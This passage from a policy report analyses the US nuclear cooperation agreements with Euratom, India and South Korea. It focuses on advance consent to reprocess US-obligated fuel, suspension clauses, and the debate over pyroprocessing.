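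Recent Japanese politics show why GAO doubted that anyone could judge the risk thirty years ahead. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, urged the country to debate more openly the role of nuclear weapons in its defence, according to *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026). The government was considering whether to revise its 1967 pledge not to produce, possess or host such weapons. In a poll that April, 75 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the pledge. A revision might only let Japan host American weapons, without allowing it to build its own.

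Neither the debate nor a revised pledge would by itself breach the 1988 agreement. If American officials became worried about the 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in Japan, they would have to persuade the Japanese government, argue that a lawful change of policy was an "exceptional case", or give notice to end the agreement. Notice would take effect after six months, and by Milhollin's estimate a country could turn plutonium oxide into a weapon in one to three weeks.

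## Euratom: a partner strong enough to resist an American veto

For decades the governments of Western Europe could reprocess American-origin fuel in their own plants without asking Washington. They dealt with the United States jointly, through an organisation called Euratom, whose early agreements gave the United States no right to approve reprocessing inside its territory. In 1978 Congress told the President to obtain that right. The two sides signed a new agreement in 1995, but it approved reprocessing at all the listed European plants in advance, and only the President could suspend that approval.

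### One market and one negotiator

Six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. Its members are now the 27 states of the European Union, and the EU's Council and Commission act for it. Its treaty created a common market in nuclear materials and made Euratom the legal owner of the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil programmes. The Commission's inspectors check the accounts of nuclear material at civil plants in every member state, including nuclear-armed states.

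The common market is the main reason for having a single agreement with Washington. If Germany and France had each signed their own, a German utility would normally have needed American consent to send American-origin fuel to La Hague, because the fuel would have moved from one American partner to another. Under the single agreement, Euratom is the partner, so fuel sent from Germany to France stays within the partner's territory. Negotiating jointly also made it harder for the United States to offer one government better terms than the others.

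The first agreement took effect in August 1958 and an additional one in July 1960. American law did not yet require a consent right over reprocessing, and the Eisenhower administration wanted to encourage European integration and find buyers for American reactors. The administration accepted Euratom's inspectors in place of its own but kept the right to approve each export of American material from the Community. Fuel could therefore go from Germany to France and come back as plutonium without American approval, but sending the same plutonium to Switzerland required it.

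### Sixteen yearly exemptions

The 1978 Act required the President to renegotiate the older agreements and barred fuel exports to partners that were free to reprocess without American approval. Without an exception, the Act would have ended American fuel sales to Euratom, so Congress wrote one into Section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act. A partner that agreed to renegotiate could keep receiving fuel for two years. After that, the President could extend the exception by executive order, twelve months at a time, for a group of nations, which in practice meant Euratom. To do so, he had to determine that ending cooperation would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger American security, and then notify Congress.

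President Carter issued the first of these orders in 1980. Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton continued them every year until 1995, making sixteen in all.

The orders kept trade going and preserved the American position that Euratom had not yet met the law's requirements, but they did little to make Euratom meet them. Each order was a formal finding that the United States would lose more by stopping its exports than by doing without the consent right, so European governments had no reason to fear the next deadline. The governments did not authorise formal negotiations on a new agreement until December 1991.

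India had some reason to resent this treatment, although Euratom's members without nuclear weapons had accepted the full-scope safeguards that India refused. Congress was willing to tolerate the lack of a US consent right in Europe for as long as the President thought necessary.

The 1960 agreement was due to expire on 31 December 1995, and this deadline put more pressure on the Europeans than the exemptions had. An executive order could exempt Euratom from the 1978 Act's export conditions but could not extend the agreement.

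### Four years of negotiation

The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council concerning the conclusion of an agreement* (1995) gives the European side of the talks, which began in March 1992 and took fifteen formal sessions. The negotiators made good progress on research, reactor safety and trade, but had much more trouble with consent. American officials wanted to confirm rights they believed earlier exports had already given them, and to bring the agreement into line with the 1978 Act. The Commission, the member states and the nuclear industry feared that American consent rights would expand unpredictably and upset plans that ran for decades. The new rights would formally apply to both sides, but the United States had no civil reprocessing for Europe to approve.

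Early in 1994 the Commission asked Secretary of State Warren Christopher, who had defended the fuel shipments to India in 1980, to have the agreement exempted from the American requirements. He refused in June, probably in part because Congress would have had to vote to approve an exempted agreement, but he promised that American negotiators would be flexible. The Europeans then concentrated on improving the terms of an American offer of advance consent.

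Both sides would have lost business without an agreement. Trade with the Community in US-obligated material would have stopped, and so would shipments of such fuel from Japan and Switzerland to European reprocessing plants. The Commission estimated that a gap of many years could put up to 10 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) of European business at risk. American companies might lose a similar amount.

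It expected a short gap to do little damage, because Europe was becoming less dependent on American supplies and most of the foreign spent fuel had already arrived. This made the threat of a lapse much weaker than it had been for India, which could not enrich uranium on a large scale. European companies had been enriching uranium commercially since the 1970s.

Most of Europe's plutonium was not subject to American rights. The Commission put the average stock in 1994 at 341 tonnes, which probably includes plutonium still inside spent fuel. It estimated that 31 per cent of this was US-obligated, or about 106 tonnes (some 13,200 significant quantities). Even an absolute American veto would not have applied to the other 235 tonnes.

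The two sides signed in Brussels on 7 November 1995. Nuclear Monitor's *US* (1995) reported that Christos Papoutsis, the EU's energy commissioner, welcomed "fair trading rules for nuclear material". President Clinton sent the agreement to Congress on 29 November, too late for the full review to finish before the old agreement expired. The new one took effect on 12 April 1996, after a gap of just over three months.

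### Reprocessing at listed plants

The Official Journal of the European Communities' *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) gives the full text. Under Article 8.2, each side "may" reprocess material covered by the agreement, and change the form of the separated plutonium, at facilities in its "delineated peaceful nuclear programme". Annex A lists those facilities. The European list originally had four reprocessing sites:

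| Site | Country | Capacity (tonnes of fuel a year) |
|---|---|---|
| La Hague | France | 1,600 |
| Marcoule | France | 400 |
| Sellafield | United Kingdom | 2,700 |
| Dounreay | United Kingdom | about 5 |

Together they could handle more than twenty times as much fuel as Japan's Tokai plant. The list also included nine plants that processed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, two of them in Belgium and one in Germany. The annex listed no reprocessing facilities in the United States.

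Euratom adds a plant much as Japan does, by sending a notice that the United States must acknowledge but cannot refuse. In the notice, Euratom confirms that the plant fully applies Euratom's safeguards rules and, if the IAEA is to inspect the plant, that suitable arrangements are in place. The two sides may discuss safeguards at the plant, but Euratom, unlike Japan, does not need prior American agreement to a safeguards concept for a new type of plant.

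Storage is even less restricted. Each side may store separated plutonium anywhere that meets an agreed level of security, and can change its list of storage sites by notifying the other. It may also ask the other side to keep that list confidential. Enrichment up to 20 per cent uranium-235 needs no further permission. Enrichment above that level is one of the few activities inside the Community for which Europe still has to ask permission, and it requires written conditions, which the parties discuss within 40 days of a request.

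For exports from the Community, the agreement replaced individual American approvals with lists of acceptable countries. A country on the American list must have made effective non-proliferation commitments and have its own nuclear agreement with the United States. Washington can remove a country after consulting Euratom, but not to gain a commercial advantage or delay European programmes. Shipments to other countries may still go ahead case by case.

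The agreement also limits how much plutonium counts as American. If 40 of the 100 tonnes of fuel in a European-built reactor came under the agreement, the rules on reprocessing would apply to only 40 per cent of the plutonium produced. American negotiators had claimed rights over other suppliers' material once it had undergone certain operations, such as use in power reactors, but the European Commission reported that they had agreed to leave existing practice unchanged.

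Owners can also exchange obligations on paper. A company might move the American obligation from a batch of plutonium in one country to an equal batch in another, which saves the cost and risk of transporting the plutonium. The total amount under American rights stays the same, but those rights may not cover the particular atoms the United States supplied.

### The emergency brake

Either side may suspend the other's permission to reprocess if it has "objective evidence" that continuing would seriously threaten security or significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The danger must also come from a situation at least as serious as one on an agreed list. For the Community, the list covers:

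- a nuclear explosion by a member state without nuclear weapons, or one by a member state with them that used material or equipment under the agreement;
- withdrawal from, or a material breach of, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the safeguards agreements or the main suppliers' export guidelines;
- an export of items under the agreement to a country without nuclear weapons that has not accepted full-scope safeguards;
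- measures by the IAEA's governing board against a member state;
- war, serious disorder or a threat of war that severely and directly endangers safeguards or security at the plants.

France was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific in the autumn of 1995 and would hardly have accepted a clause that covered every explosion.

The two sides must first consult, at Cabinet level for the United States and at Commission level for the Community. Only the President can then suspend European reprocessing, and only the Council of the European Union can suspend the American side's permission. As in the Japanese clause, the circumstances must be extreme and the suspension as short as possible. Neither side may suspend permission because it dislikes the other's fuel choices.

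The European clause is harder to use than the Japanese one. The United States could suspend its consent to Japan in part, but a decision about Euratom must apply to all its reprocessing and plutonium processing "taken as a whole". If one small member state broke its safeguards agreement, the President could not use this clause to stop that country's plants without also suspending the permission for La Hague.

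A suspension would also do little about the plutonium that was already in Europe in 1996. During a suspension, Euratom could choose to place an equivalent quantity of material under the older agreements instead. For most of that stock, those agreements gave the United States no right over reprocessing. Suspension was therefore designed to affect mainly plutonium added later, although American officials had spent years trying to secure their claims over the existing material.

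If the United States suspended its consent for a less serious reason, Article 13 would let Euratom stop cooperating or end the agreement. The article also lets either side respond if the other blocks nuclear trade the agreement provides for. The Commission had insisted on this protection because Congress could change the 1978 Act at any time. India had no comparable clause when Congress changed the conditions for supplying Tarapur.

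### What each side said it had won

Clinton's message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1995), described "very stringent controls" on reprocessing and said that the agreement met all the requirements of the 1978 Act. The United States had given Euratom long-term approval in advance because its members were close allies or friends with advanced nuclear programmes and firm non-proliferation commitments. The Commission, which like Clinton was defending the agreement to people who had to approve it, told the member governments that the American consent would in normal circumstances be "de facto irrevocable".

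Article 8 of the agreement sets out what each side may do at its listed plants, but Euratom does not promise there to wait for Washington's agreement before reprocessing. Article 13 mentions a party that "suspends its consent", which implies that the other side's reprocessing depended on consent all along. American officials could cite this implied consent as the prior approval that Congress required, while European officials could point out that Article 8 did not require them to ask for it.

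Clinton overstated the power to suspend. He told Congress that the United States could suspend its approval if reprocessing no longer met "the criteria set out in U.S. law", but the agreement contains no such test. If the accounting at a plant slowly worsened until inspectors could no longer give timely warning, the plant might fail the American standard without any event as grave as those listed in the agreement.

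The two accounts also conflict over storage. Clinton listed it among the activities the United States had approved in advance, while the Commission reported that it had removed storage from the consent mechanism. The text supports the Commission's account, since it makes storage depend only on security and a notice. This is hard to reconcile with Section 123, which requires the United States to approve storage places for separated plutonium in advance.

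Clinton had a better case when he said the agreement would upgrade American controls. Before 1996 the United States had no right to halt reprocessing at La Hague, and the agreement gave it one for emergencies. But on exports from the Community, the United States gave up a control that had actually required the Europeans to ask permission. The Commission called the change "a major improvement" for Europe.

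GAO's objections to the Japanese agreement partly applied here, because Euratom could add a reprocessing plant in a country without nuclear weapons just by sending a notice. But all four original sites were in France and Britain, where timely warning was much less of a concern. Clinton did not ask for an exemption from the Act, and Congress did not enact a resolution to stop the agreement.

### Why Euratom got these terms

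Euratom had been legally reprocessing American-origin fuel for years when the talks began. The United States could keep India waiting because India could not start reprocessing without American agreement, and Japan had faced the same problem at Tokai. In Europe, a deadlock would not affect the plants until the old agreement expired. Even then, the immediate effect would have been to stop trade, and American exporters would have shared the loss.

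Euratom's inspectors also weakened the case for an American veto. They did not work for the governments whose plants they inspected, and the United States had relied on them since the first agreements. The 1995 agreement requires safeguards by both Euratom and the IAEA. If the IAEA's safeguards lapse, Euratom must arrange equivalent inspections with the agency or, if that is impossible, assure the United States that Euratom's own are as effective. India could offer only IAEA inspections, and American officials had questioned whether those would work at its reprocessing plant.

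Still, Euratom did not get the exemption it had asked for. It accepted an American right to suspend reprocessing, though it never expected this right to matter. It cared more about secure terms for its industry than about keeping the Americans out entirely.

Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* called the blanket consents for Euratom, Japan and India "problematic precedents" that countries such as South Korea were trying to follow. Fred McGoldrick, who used to negotiate nuclear cooperation agreements for the State Department, told Horner in 2010 that apart from India, only Japan and the EU had agreements that allowed them to reprocess on their own territory (*India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing*).

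### The end of the first term and Britain's departure

The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026. It renews automatically for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice before a term ends. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin still listed it among American nuclear agreements, noted its automatic renewals and mentioned no notice of termination, so it has almost certainly renewed until April 2031. To leave then, either side would have to give notice by about October 2030, whereas the United States can now end its agreement with Japan at any time on six months' notice.

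Leaving the agreement would also be slower. Safeguards, the peaceful-use promise and export controls continue after termination, but the parties would have to decide together whether the reprocessing rules do. If they disagreed, most material from before 1996 would again come under the old terms, and a three-member tribunal would decide about the rest. The whole agreement would stay in force until the tribunal ruled. If it ruled that the controls had ended, the United States could demand its material back, but would have to pay fair market value and the costs of removal. Under the Japanese treaty, by contrast, the American consent right continues automatically after termination.

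Euratom membership determines which of these rules apply to a country. Sweden and Finland joined the European Union in 1995, and the new Euratom agreement replaced their narrower consents from the 1980s with looser terms. It did the same for later members that had nuclear agreements with the United States.

The US-Euratom agreement had no provision for a country that left, so Britain needed its own agreement to continue nuclear trade with the United States after leaving the EU and Euratom. The two governments signed one on 4 May 2018. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the day Britain's transition period ended, which avoided a gap like the one in 1996. The agreement lasts until the end of 2050. Kerr and Nikitin list no renewal terms, so the two countries would have to negotiate again to continue it. Britain also had to set up its own safeguards inspectorate to replace Euratom's.

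Countries outside Euratom still need US approval to send US-obligated material to its plants for reprocessing. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) gave notice of a proposed approval for Australia to send such material to France. A German or Swedish owner could send similar material there without US approval.

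## India's second agreement: advance consent tied to a new, inspected plant

In 2008 the United States gave India the kind of long-term consent it had previously given only to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and it kept part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors. The consent would therefore take effect only when India had built a new plant solely for reprocessing material under IAEA safeguards and the two governments had agreed on procedures for using it. They agreed on the procedures in 2010, but India does not appear to have built the plant.

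### India's exemption and its offer

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in July 2005 that they would work towards full civil nuclear trade. India still refused full-scope safeguards, so in 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the President waive several requirements of the Atomic Energy Act for India alone. The new agreement could take effect only if Congress voted for it, whereas the Japanese and Euratom agreements could take effect unless Congress blocked them. The House approved it by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which the main exporting countries belong, exempted India from some of its rules in September 2008, and the agreement entered into force on 6 December.

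India wanted reprocessing rights partly because of Tarapur and partly, as Horner reported, as a sign that it ranked among the advanced nuclear states. Washington resisted at first. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2010 that a 1982 national security memorandum had limited reprocessing consent to Europe and Japan. India's plan for separating its civil and military facilities was another obstacle, since it put no reprocessing plant under safeguards. According to Outlook India's *The Heart of the Matter*, India proposed a compromise in which it would build a special plant for American fuel and open it to inspectors.

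### A consent that waits for a plant

In Article 6 of the 2008 *Agreement for Cooperation*, the two governments "grant each other consent to reprocess" material covered by the agreement. This consent takes effect only after India establishes "a new national reprocessing facility" for safeguarded material and both sides agree on procedures.

The wording gave India consent in principle, so American officials could no longer cite a general policy against reprocessing, as they had over Tarapur. They could negotiate only about where and how India would reprocess. The article also required talks to begin within six months of a request and to finish within a year, while the 1963 clause had set no deadline.

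A new plant is easier to inspect than an existing one. Inspectors can ask for measuring equipment and access points before construction begins. Because only safeguarded material may enter the plant, all the plutonium that comes out should appear in the inspectors' accounts. If the plant also handled military fuel, the operator could attribute a gap in the civil accounts to material that inspectors were not allowed to see.

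The dedicated plant was meant to keep American plutonium separate from India's existing weapons programme. For the same reason, India may use the separated plutonium only in facilities under permanent IAEA safeguards. The timely-warning test had a different aim, early warning of a first bomb, which was no longer relevant because India already had about 70 nuclear weapons in 2010, according to an estimate cited in Cole Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*.

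A separate plant cannot stop imported uranium from helping the weapons programme indirectly. According to Harvey's figures, India produced about 300 tons of uranium a year, of which its weapons-plutonium reactors needed 35 tons and its enrichment plants 10. That left 255 tons for power reactors, which needed about 430 tons to run at 80 per cent of capacity. Imports could fill the 175-ton gap, so India would no longer have to choose between electricity and weapons.

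India would have to pay for the plant and find the technology. According to the Arms Control Association, the Bush administration told Congress it would not help India design, build or operate sensitive nuclear facilities. Until India built the plant, American officials had nothing to approve or refuse. India would therefore be responsible for any delay in building it, whereas Japan could blame Washington for its delays in the 1970s.

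### The two plants

India asked for talks on reprocessing procedures on 3 February 2009. It reportedly would not sign contracts with American nuclear companies until the talks succeeded, which gave Washington a commercial reason to finish them. The negotiators first met that July and completed the text on 29 March 2010. Energy Secretary Steven Chu sent it to Congress on 11 May. Under the 2008 law approving the agreement, Congress had 30 days of session to enact a resolution against it, twice the usual period for a reprocessing approval, but it enacted none. The governments signed the arrangement on 30 July, and it took effect on 21 September, according to an Indian minister's answer in the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (*Indo US Nuclear Reprocessing Treaty*, 2011).

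The U.S. and Indian governments' *Arrangements and Procedures* allows two reprocessing plants, although the 2008 agreement mentioned only one. India had set aside sites for American reactors on opposite sides of the country, in Gujarat and Andhra Pradesh. Horner's sources said India wanted a plant at each site to avoid moving spent fuel and plutonium between them.

When a plant is ready, India notifies the United States of its owner, location and planned capacity. India must also confirm that it has agreed on safeguards with the IAEA and will guard the plant to the required standard. As with Japan and Euratom, the United States has 30 days to respond and can only acknowledge the notice.

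The arrangement also sets minimum requirements for safeguards. India must:

- give the IAEA design information as early as possible, and leave out features that would prevent effective safeguards;
- let the agency install its own instruments and surveillance equipment and, if it asks, run a laboratory on the site;
- help it measure the main quantities of material inside the process while the plant is running;
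- clear the process lines once a year, so that inspectors can check the stock as far as is practicable;
- help inspectors resolve discrepancies in the accounts promptly.

These requirements address part of Milhollin's objection about measurement errors at PREFRE, but they cannot remove such errors. The arrangement sets no limit on how much plutonium may remain unaccounted for. It also sets no limit on how much plutonium India may separate, and requires only that India take into account the importance of balancing supply and demand.

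American officials get much less access than the IAEA. They may visit within six months of a plant's opening and then once in every five-year period, at a time both governments accept. A team of up to ten people may look at the perimeter, the entrances and the central alarm station, but may not use equipment. The two sides then write a confidential joint report. The visitors check the plant's security and not its plutonium accounts, so Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic analyst, overstated the visits when he objected in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that they amounted to "IAEA-plus inspections". To learn about the accounts, the United States can ask India, or the IAEA with India's permission, to report India's inventories of material under the 2008 agreement.

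India's consent is narrower than Japan's or Euratom's in one respect, because those partners can add new plants by sending a notice, while India would need a new arrangement for a third plant. The Congressional Research Service notes that this arrangement would have to go before Congress. American officials would not be entirely free to refuse, since both governments have promised to "pursue the steps necessary" for additional plants. India may also expand the first two plants without asking again, so the two-plant limit does little to restrict its total capacity.

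Congress also tried to keep India from getting easier terms from other suppliers. The 2008 law required the President to certify that the United States would "pursue efforts" to have those suppliers attach similar procedures to any reprocessing consent. Chu gave the certification, but it did not bind the other suppliers.

### How suspension would work

Either government may suspend the arrangement if it determines that suspension is unavoidable and that continued reprocessing of US-obligated material at a plant would seriously threaten its own national security or the physical protection of the plant or the material there. An agreed minute excludes several motives for suspension, including disagreement about fuel-cycle choices, commercial advantage and a wish to delay peaceful nuclear work.

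The steps are:

1. A government decides at its highest level to seek suspension.
2. The two governments consult, giving special consideration to India's need to keep its reactors running and to possible losses to its economy.
3. If the government still wants to suspend, it notifies the other in writing and gives its reasons.
4. The suspension applies to the plant concerned, to the smallest extent and for the shortest time necessary. It may last no more than three months unless the suspending government gives specific written reasons for extending it.
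5. Within the first three months, both governments review the matter at the highest levels.
6. If the suspension lasts more than six months, they consult about compensation for lost electricity and disrupted contracts.

India had wanted a firm promise of compensation, but the United States refused, according to Hibbs. Fred McGoldrick, the former American negotiator, told Horner that the duty to consult did not create a duty to pay. During a suspension, the plant could keep reprocessing fuel that was not US-obligated.

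### The dispute over suspension

Chellaney argued that the American right to suspend was unrestricted and that the assurances around it were only political. Harvey thought the arrangement could "effectively be suspended for any reason", because he read the two conditions as alternatives. The text does not support Harvey's reading, because it joins the conditions with "and".

Chellaney was right that the United States could impose a suspension alone. Each government judges for itself whether the conditions for suspension exist, and can extend a suspension without the other's agreement. The United States would need "objective evidence" of a danger under the Euratom agreement, but under the Indian arrangement its own determination is enough. India cannot appeal to a court or arbitrator, because the 2008 agreement provides only for negotiation. Chellaney contrasted this with Japan's arbitration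 clause, though arbitration under that clause requires both governments' consent.

"Unfettered" is still too strong. Suspending the arrangement merely because American officials disliked India's growing plutonium stock would breach it. The United States also could not switch off the plant, so it would have to rely on the Indian operator to stop reprocessing the American fuel.

Much of the quarrel was about nuclear tests. Hibbs reported that India refused to let the arrangement name a test as a ground for suspension. The text does not mention tests. McGoldrick saw some "wiggle room", because the United States could argue that a test cast doubt on the purpose of the reprocessing. Chellaney also thought a test would allow suspension. He read the minute as ruling out only reasons that concerned peaceful activities. But his quotation omitted a phrase that also rules out differences over "activities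 covered by Article 2.4" of the 2008 agreement, which include India's uninspected and military activities. India could therefore argue that a test using its own plutonium was no ground for suspension. The United States could reply that it was responding to a security threat rather than a difference of opinion.

The United States could also act under the 2008 agreement. Either party may end the agreement on a year's notice and may stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail. It may then demand the return of what it supplied and of the plutonium produced from it, after paying fair market value and the costs of removal. An observer told Horner that the United States could halt reprocessing this way. It would have to demand the material before the agreement ended, because the article on suspension and return is not listed among those that survive termination. Article 6, which contains the consent,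 is listed.

Some Indian critics worried more about losing fuel for expensive new reactors. Varadarajan (2008), in *The Bush-Berman bombshell and the ghosts of Tarapur*, argued that American promises to help restore supplies covered any interruption and would outlast the agreement. He was angry that the State Department had told Congress that the promises covered only interruptions that were not India's fault and would lapse on termination, and that the reprocessing consent would not be "permanent" either. On termination, the text mostly favours the State Department. Only one paragraph of the fuel article is listed as surviving, the one on permanent safeguards and the "corrective measures" India may take if foreign supplies stop. But another clause disclaims any intent to reduce India's rights under the fuel article, so India had some basis for its claim.

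McGoldrick thought the larger concession was giving India long-term consent at all, because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have it. The agreement's text supports his view, because once a new plant opened, the United States could no longer prevent reprocessing by withholding a decision, as it had at Tarapur. To suspend consent, it would have to declare a serious threat at the highest level of government, justify the suspension in writing and discuss compensation if the suspension lasted. A President might do this after a nuclear test, but would be unlikely to do it to slow an ordinary reprocessing programme.

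### What India has built and bought since

In March 2011 the Indian government told parliament that it had not chosen a site for either plant. Since then, there has been no public sign that India has notified the United States of a finished plant.

India did open another reprocessing plant at Tarapur in January 2011, with a capacity of 100 tonnes a year. IAEA experts told World Nuclear News that no safeguards agreement covered it (*India opens new reprocessing plant*), so it could not be one of the two. According to another answer in the Lok Sabha, India also planned three larger plants that would combine reprocessing with waste treatment, the first at Tarapur. They were for fuel from India's own type of heavy-water reactor. In February 2025 the government still listed building such plants among its aims, in a statement in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025).

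India has not needed American fuel to get plutonium for its breeder programme. Its prototype breeder reactor started a self-sustaining chain reaction in April 2026 (American Nuclear Society, *India’s PFBR attains criticality at last*, 2026). Its plutonium came from heavy-water reactor fuel, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. Plutonium from US-obligated fuel could not have been used, because India insisted on keeping the reactor outside safeguards.

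India has also not bought the American reactors it wanted the two plants for. A 2010 law that made suppliers liable for accidents discouraged American companies for years. India has since changed its liability rules, but in July 2026 the two countries were still only exploring opportunities, according to Pandey's *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official* (2026). Their energy ministers discussed India's nuclear plans again in September, but Business Standard's *Power minister discusses nuclear roadmap, AI power infrastructure with US* (2026) reported no sale. India has other suppliers. Russia has been building reactors at Kudankulam, and in July 2026 India and Australia completed the terms for long-term uranium exports, according to IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India’s nuclear power projects* (2026).

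The dedicated-plant condition has therefore not really been tested. Without new American fuel, India has had little reason to pay for a plant to reprocess it, so its failure to build one is not evidence that the condition deterred it.

Spent fuel from American supplies to Tarapur under the 1963 agreement may still be an exception. Chellaney and Hibbs both wrote that India could reprocess it in the new plants, but the text of the 2008 agreement makes this doubtful. The agreement covers material transferred "pursuant to this Agreement", and only once the receiving government has confirmed that the agreement applies to it. Unlike Japan's 1988 treaty, it has no clause that brings in material supplied under its predecessor. Unless the governments have a separate understanding, the 2010 arrangement probably applies to no fuel at present, and they have still not settled who may decide about Tarapur's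 old spent fuel.

The station's two American-built reactors are running again after a long refurbishment, according to World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid*. They too arrived under the 1963 agreement, so the fuel they use now would not become US-obligated under the 2008 agreement just because General Electric built them.

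## South Korea: an ally refused advance consent

South Korea began asking the United States in 2010 for long-term consent like Japan's and still does not have it, although it is a treaty ally with 26 power reactors and a large business building them abroad. Under the agreement that took effect in November 2015, it needs US approval before it can reprocess US-obligated fuel at home. President Trump promised in 2025 to support a process leading to Korean enrichment and reprocessing, but by November 2026 talks on carrying out that promise had stalled.

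### Why Washington was wary

In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee looked into building nuclear weapons, because North Korea was becoming more threatening and American troops might leave the peninsula. His government approached foreign suppliers for sensitive technology and agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States responded by making its technical help depend on a new commitment to peaceful use (Orta 2026, *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*). South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and dropped the French purchase the following year. When South Korea later asked to reprocess, American officials could remember that Park's government had wanted a plant for weapons.

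South Korea's record since then is good, except for two undeclared experiments. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. That same year it brought into force an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work as well as check declared material.

North Korea gave Washington another reason to refuse. In a 1992 joint declaration, the two Koreas promised not to possess "nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities". The North broke the promise repeatedly, but American officials wanted the South to keep it so that they could hold the North to the same terms if disarmament talks resumed. This was a weak reason even in 2010, since it tied South Korea's fuel policy to a promise that its enemy was ignoring. Washington also worried that a South Korean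 plant would set an example for other countries in the region.

South Korea argues for reprocessing largely as a way to deal with its spent fuel. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, calls it arguably the only realistic way to greatly reduce the volume of high-level waste, and expected the storage pools at the Kori plant to fill up by 2026. In September 2025, the plant's operator told the National Assembly that Kori and another plant, Hanbit, would reach their limits by the early 2030s. Even that is probably too soon for reprocessing to help, given how long Japan has taken to build Rokkasho. Storing older fuel above ground in dry casks would be quicker, and the operator hopes to have a Korean cask design approved by 2027.

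Orta puts South Korea's stock of spent fuel at about 19,110 tonnes in 2024. Some of it comes from heavy-water reactors, whose spent fuel contains less plutonium than the usual 1 per cent. Even at an average of half a per cent, the stock would hold about 95 tonnes of plutonium, or nearly 12,000 significant quantities.

### Pyroprocessing

South Korea hoped to overcome American objections with a different technique. Ordinary reprocessing dissolves spent fuel in acid and uses a solvent to draw out the uranium and plutonium, which can leave the plant as separate, nearly pure products. Pyroprocessing uses molten salt and an electric current instead:

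1. Operators chop up the fuel and heat it, which drives off some of the radioactive gases.
2. In a bath of molten salt, a current strips the oxygen from the fuel and leaves metal.
3. In a second bath, at about 500°C, a current dissolves the metal and deposits most of the uranium on a solid electrode.
4. A liquid-metal electrode then collects the plutonium, along with other heavy elements such as americium and curium, some uranium and a little of the waste.
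5. The plant turns this mixture into fuel for fast reactors, while most of the remaining waste stays in the salt.

Supporters, including the state laboratory that developed the Korean version, argue that this is safer because the plutonium never comes out pure. The mixture is hot and radioactive, so a thief would need shielding, and a weapon-maker would have to purify it. Supporters also expect the process to reduce long-lived waste, though only if South Korea builds fast reactors to burn the product.

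Critics reply that the mixture is much less radioactive than the spent fuel it came from. A government that owned the plant could extract the plutonium by ordinary chemical means, in a smaller facility than it would need for spent fuel. It might also be able to get a purer product by running the equipment differently. In 2009 specialists from several American national laboratories compared the method with ordinary reprocessing and found only a modest reduction in proliferation risk, mostly the risk from groups other than governments.

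This matters under the timely-warning test because pyroprocessing shortens the time a country needs to make a weapon, though by less than a plant producing pure plutonium would. It may also lengthen the time inspectors need to notice a diversion, because the plutonium is spread unevenly through salt, metal and electrodes and is harder to sample than the well-mixed solution in an ordinary plant's tanks. Supporters have the better argument about theft, but critics are more convincing about the risk that the partner's own government might one day want a weapon, which is the main reason the consent right exists. The 1977 joint study at Tokai had raised much the same objection to coprocessing.

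Calling pyroprocessing "recycling" instead of "reprocessing", as its supporters sometimes do, makes little legal difference, because the 1978 Act also requires American approval for other ways of altering irradiated material.

### The 2015 agreement: a route to consent

The previous agreement was due to expire in March 2014. Negotiators could not agree on enrichment and reprocessing in time, so they extended it for two years to avoid disrupting trade, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator, described his government's answer in 2013 as "not now" rather than "no, never".

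The two governments signed the new agreement in June 2015. It runs for twenty years, with one automatic extension of five. South Korea gained three permissions related to spent fuel:

- It may send US-obligated spent fuel abroad for reprocessing into new reactor fuel without asking again, although the Congressional Research Service (2015) knew of no plans to do so. The destination must be a country that both governments consider safe.
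- Its laboratories may examine irradiated fuel rods, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 25* reported from an official fact sheet.
- Its scientists may do early pyroprocessing experiments, according to News Sniffer's *U.S. and South Korea Reach Revised Nuclear Deal*, a copy of a New York Times report. These cover the stage that turns the fuel into metal, before any plutonium is separated.

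The agreement set out a procedure for considering anything more. Countryman (2015) explained it to the Senate for the State Department in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman*. A new High-Level Bilateral Commission, led by the American Deputy Secretary of Energy and a Korean vice foreign minister, would examine whether each possible method of reprocessing and enrichment was technically feasible, economically viable, possible to safeguard and acceptable on non-proliferation grounds. It would draw on a ten-year Joint Fuel Cycle Study of pyroprocessing and other options that the two countries began in 2011. If the results were satisfactory, the governments could agree in writing to an advance consent. The Secretary of Energy would have the final say on whether that consent significantly increased the risk of proliferation. Enrichment could go no higher than 20 per cent uranium-235.

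Both governments could present this as a success. American officials stressed that they had not consented to reprocessing in South Korea, while Korean officials stressed that they now had a way to get that consent. But each step needed American agreement. The commission met in 2016, 2017 and 2018, then stopped meeting. The joint study ended as planned in 2021, when South Korea's science ministry reported that the study's findings on pyroprocessing were largely inconclusive and that more research was needed.

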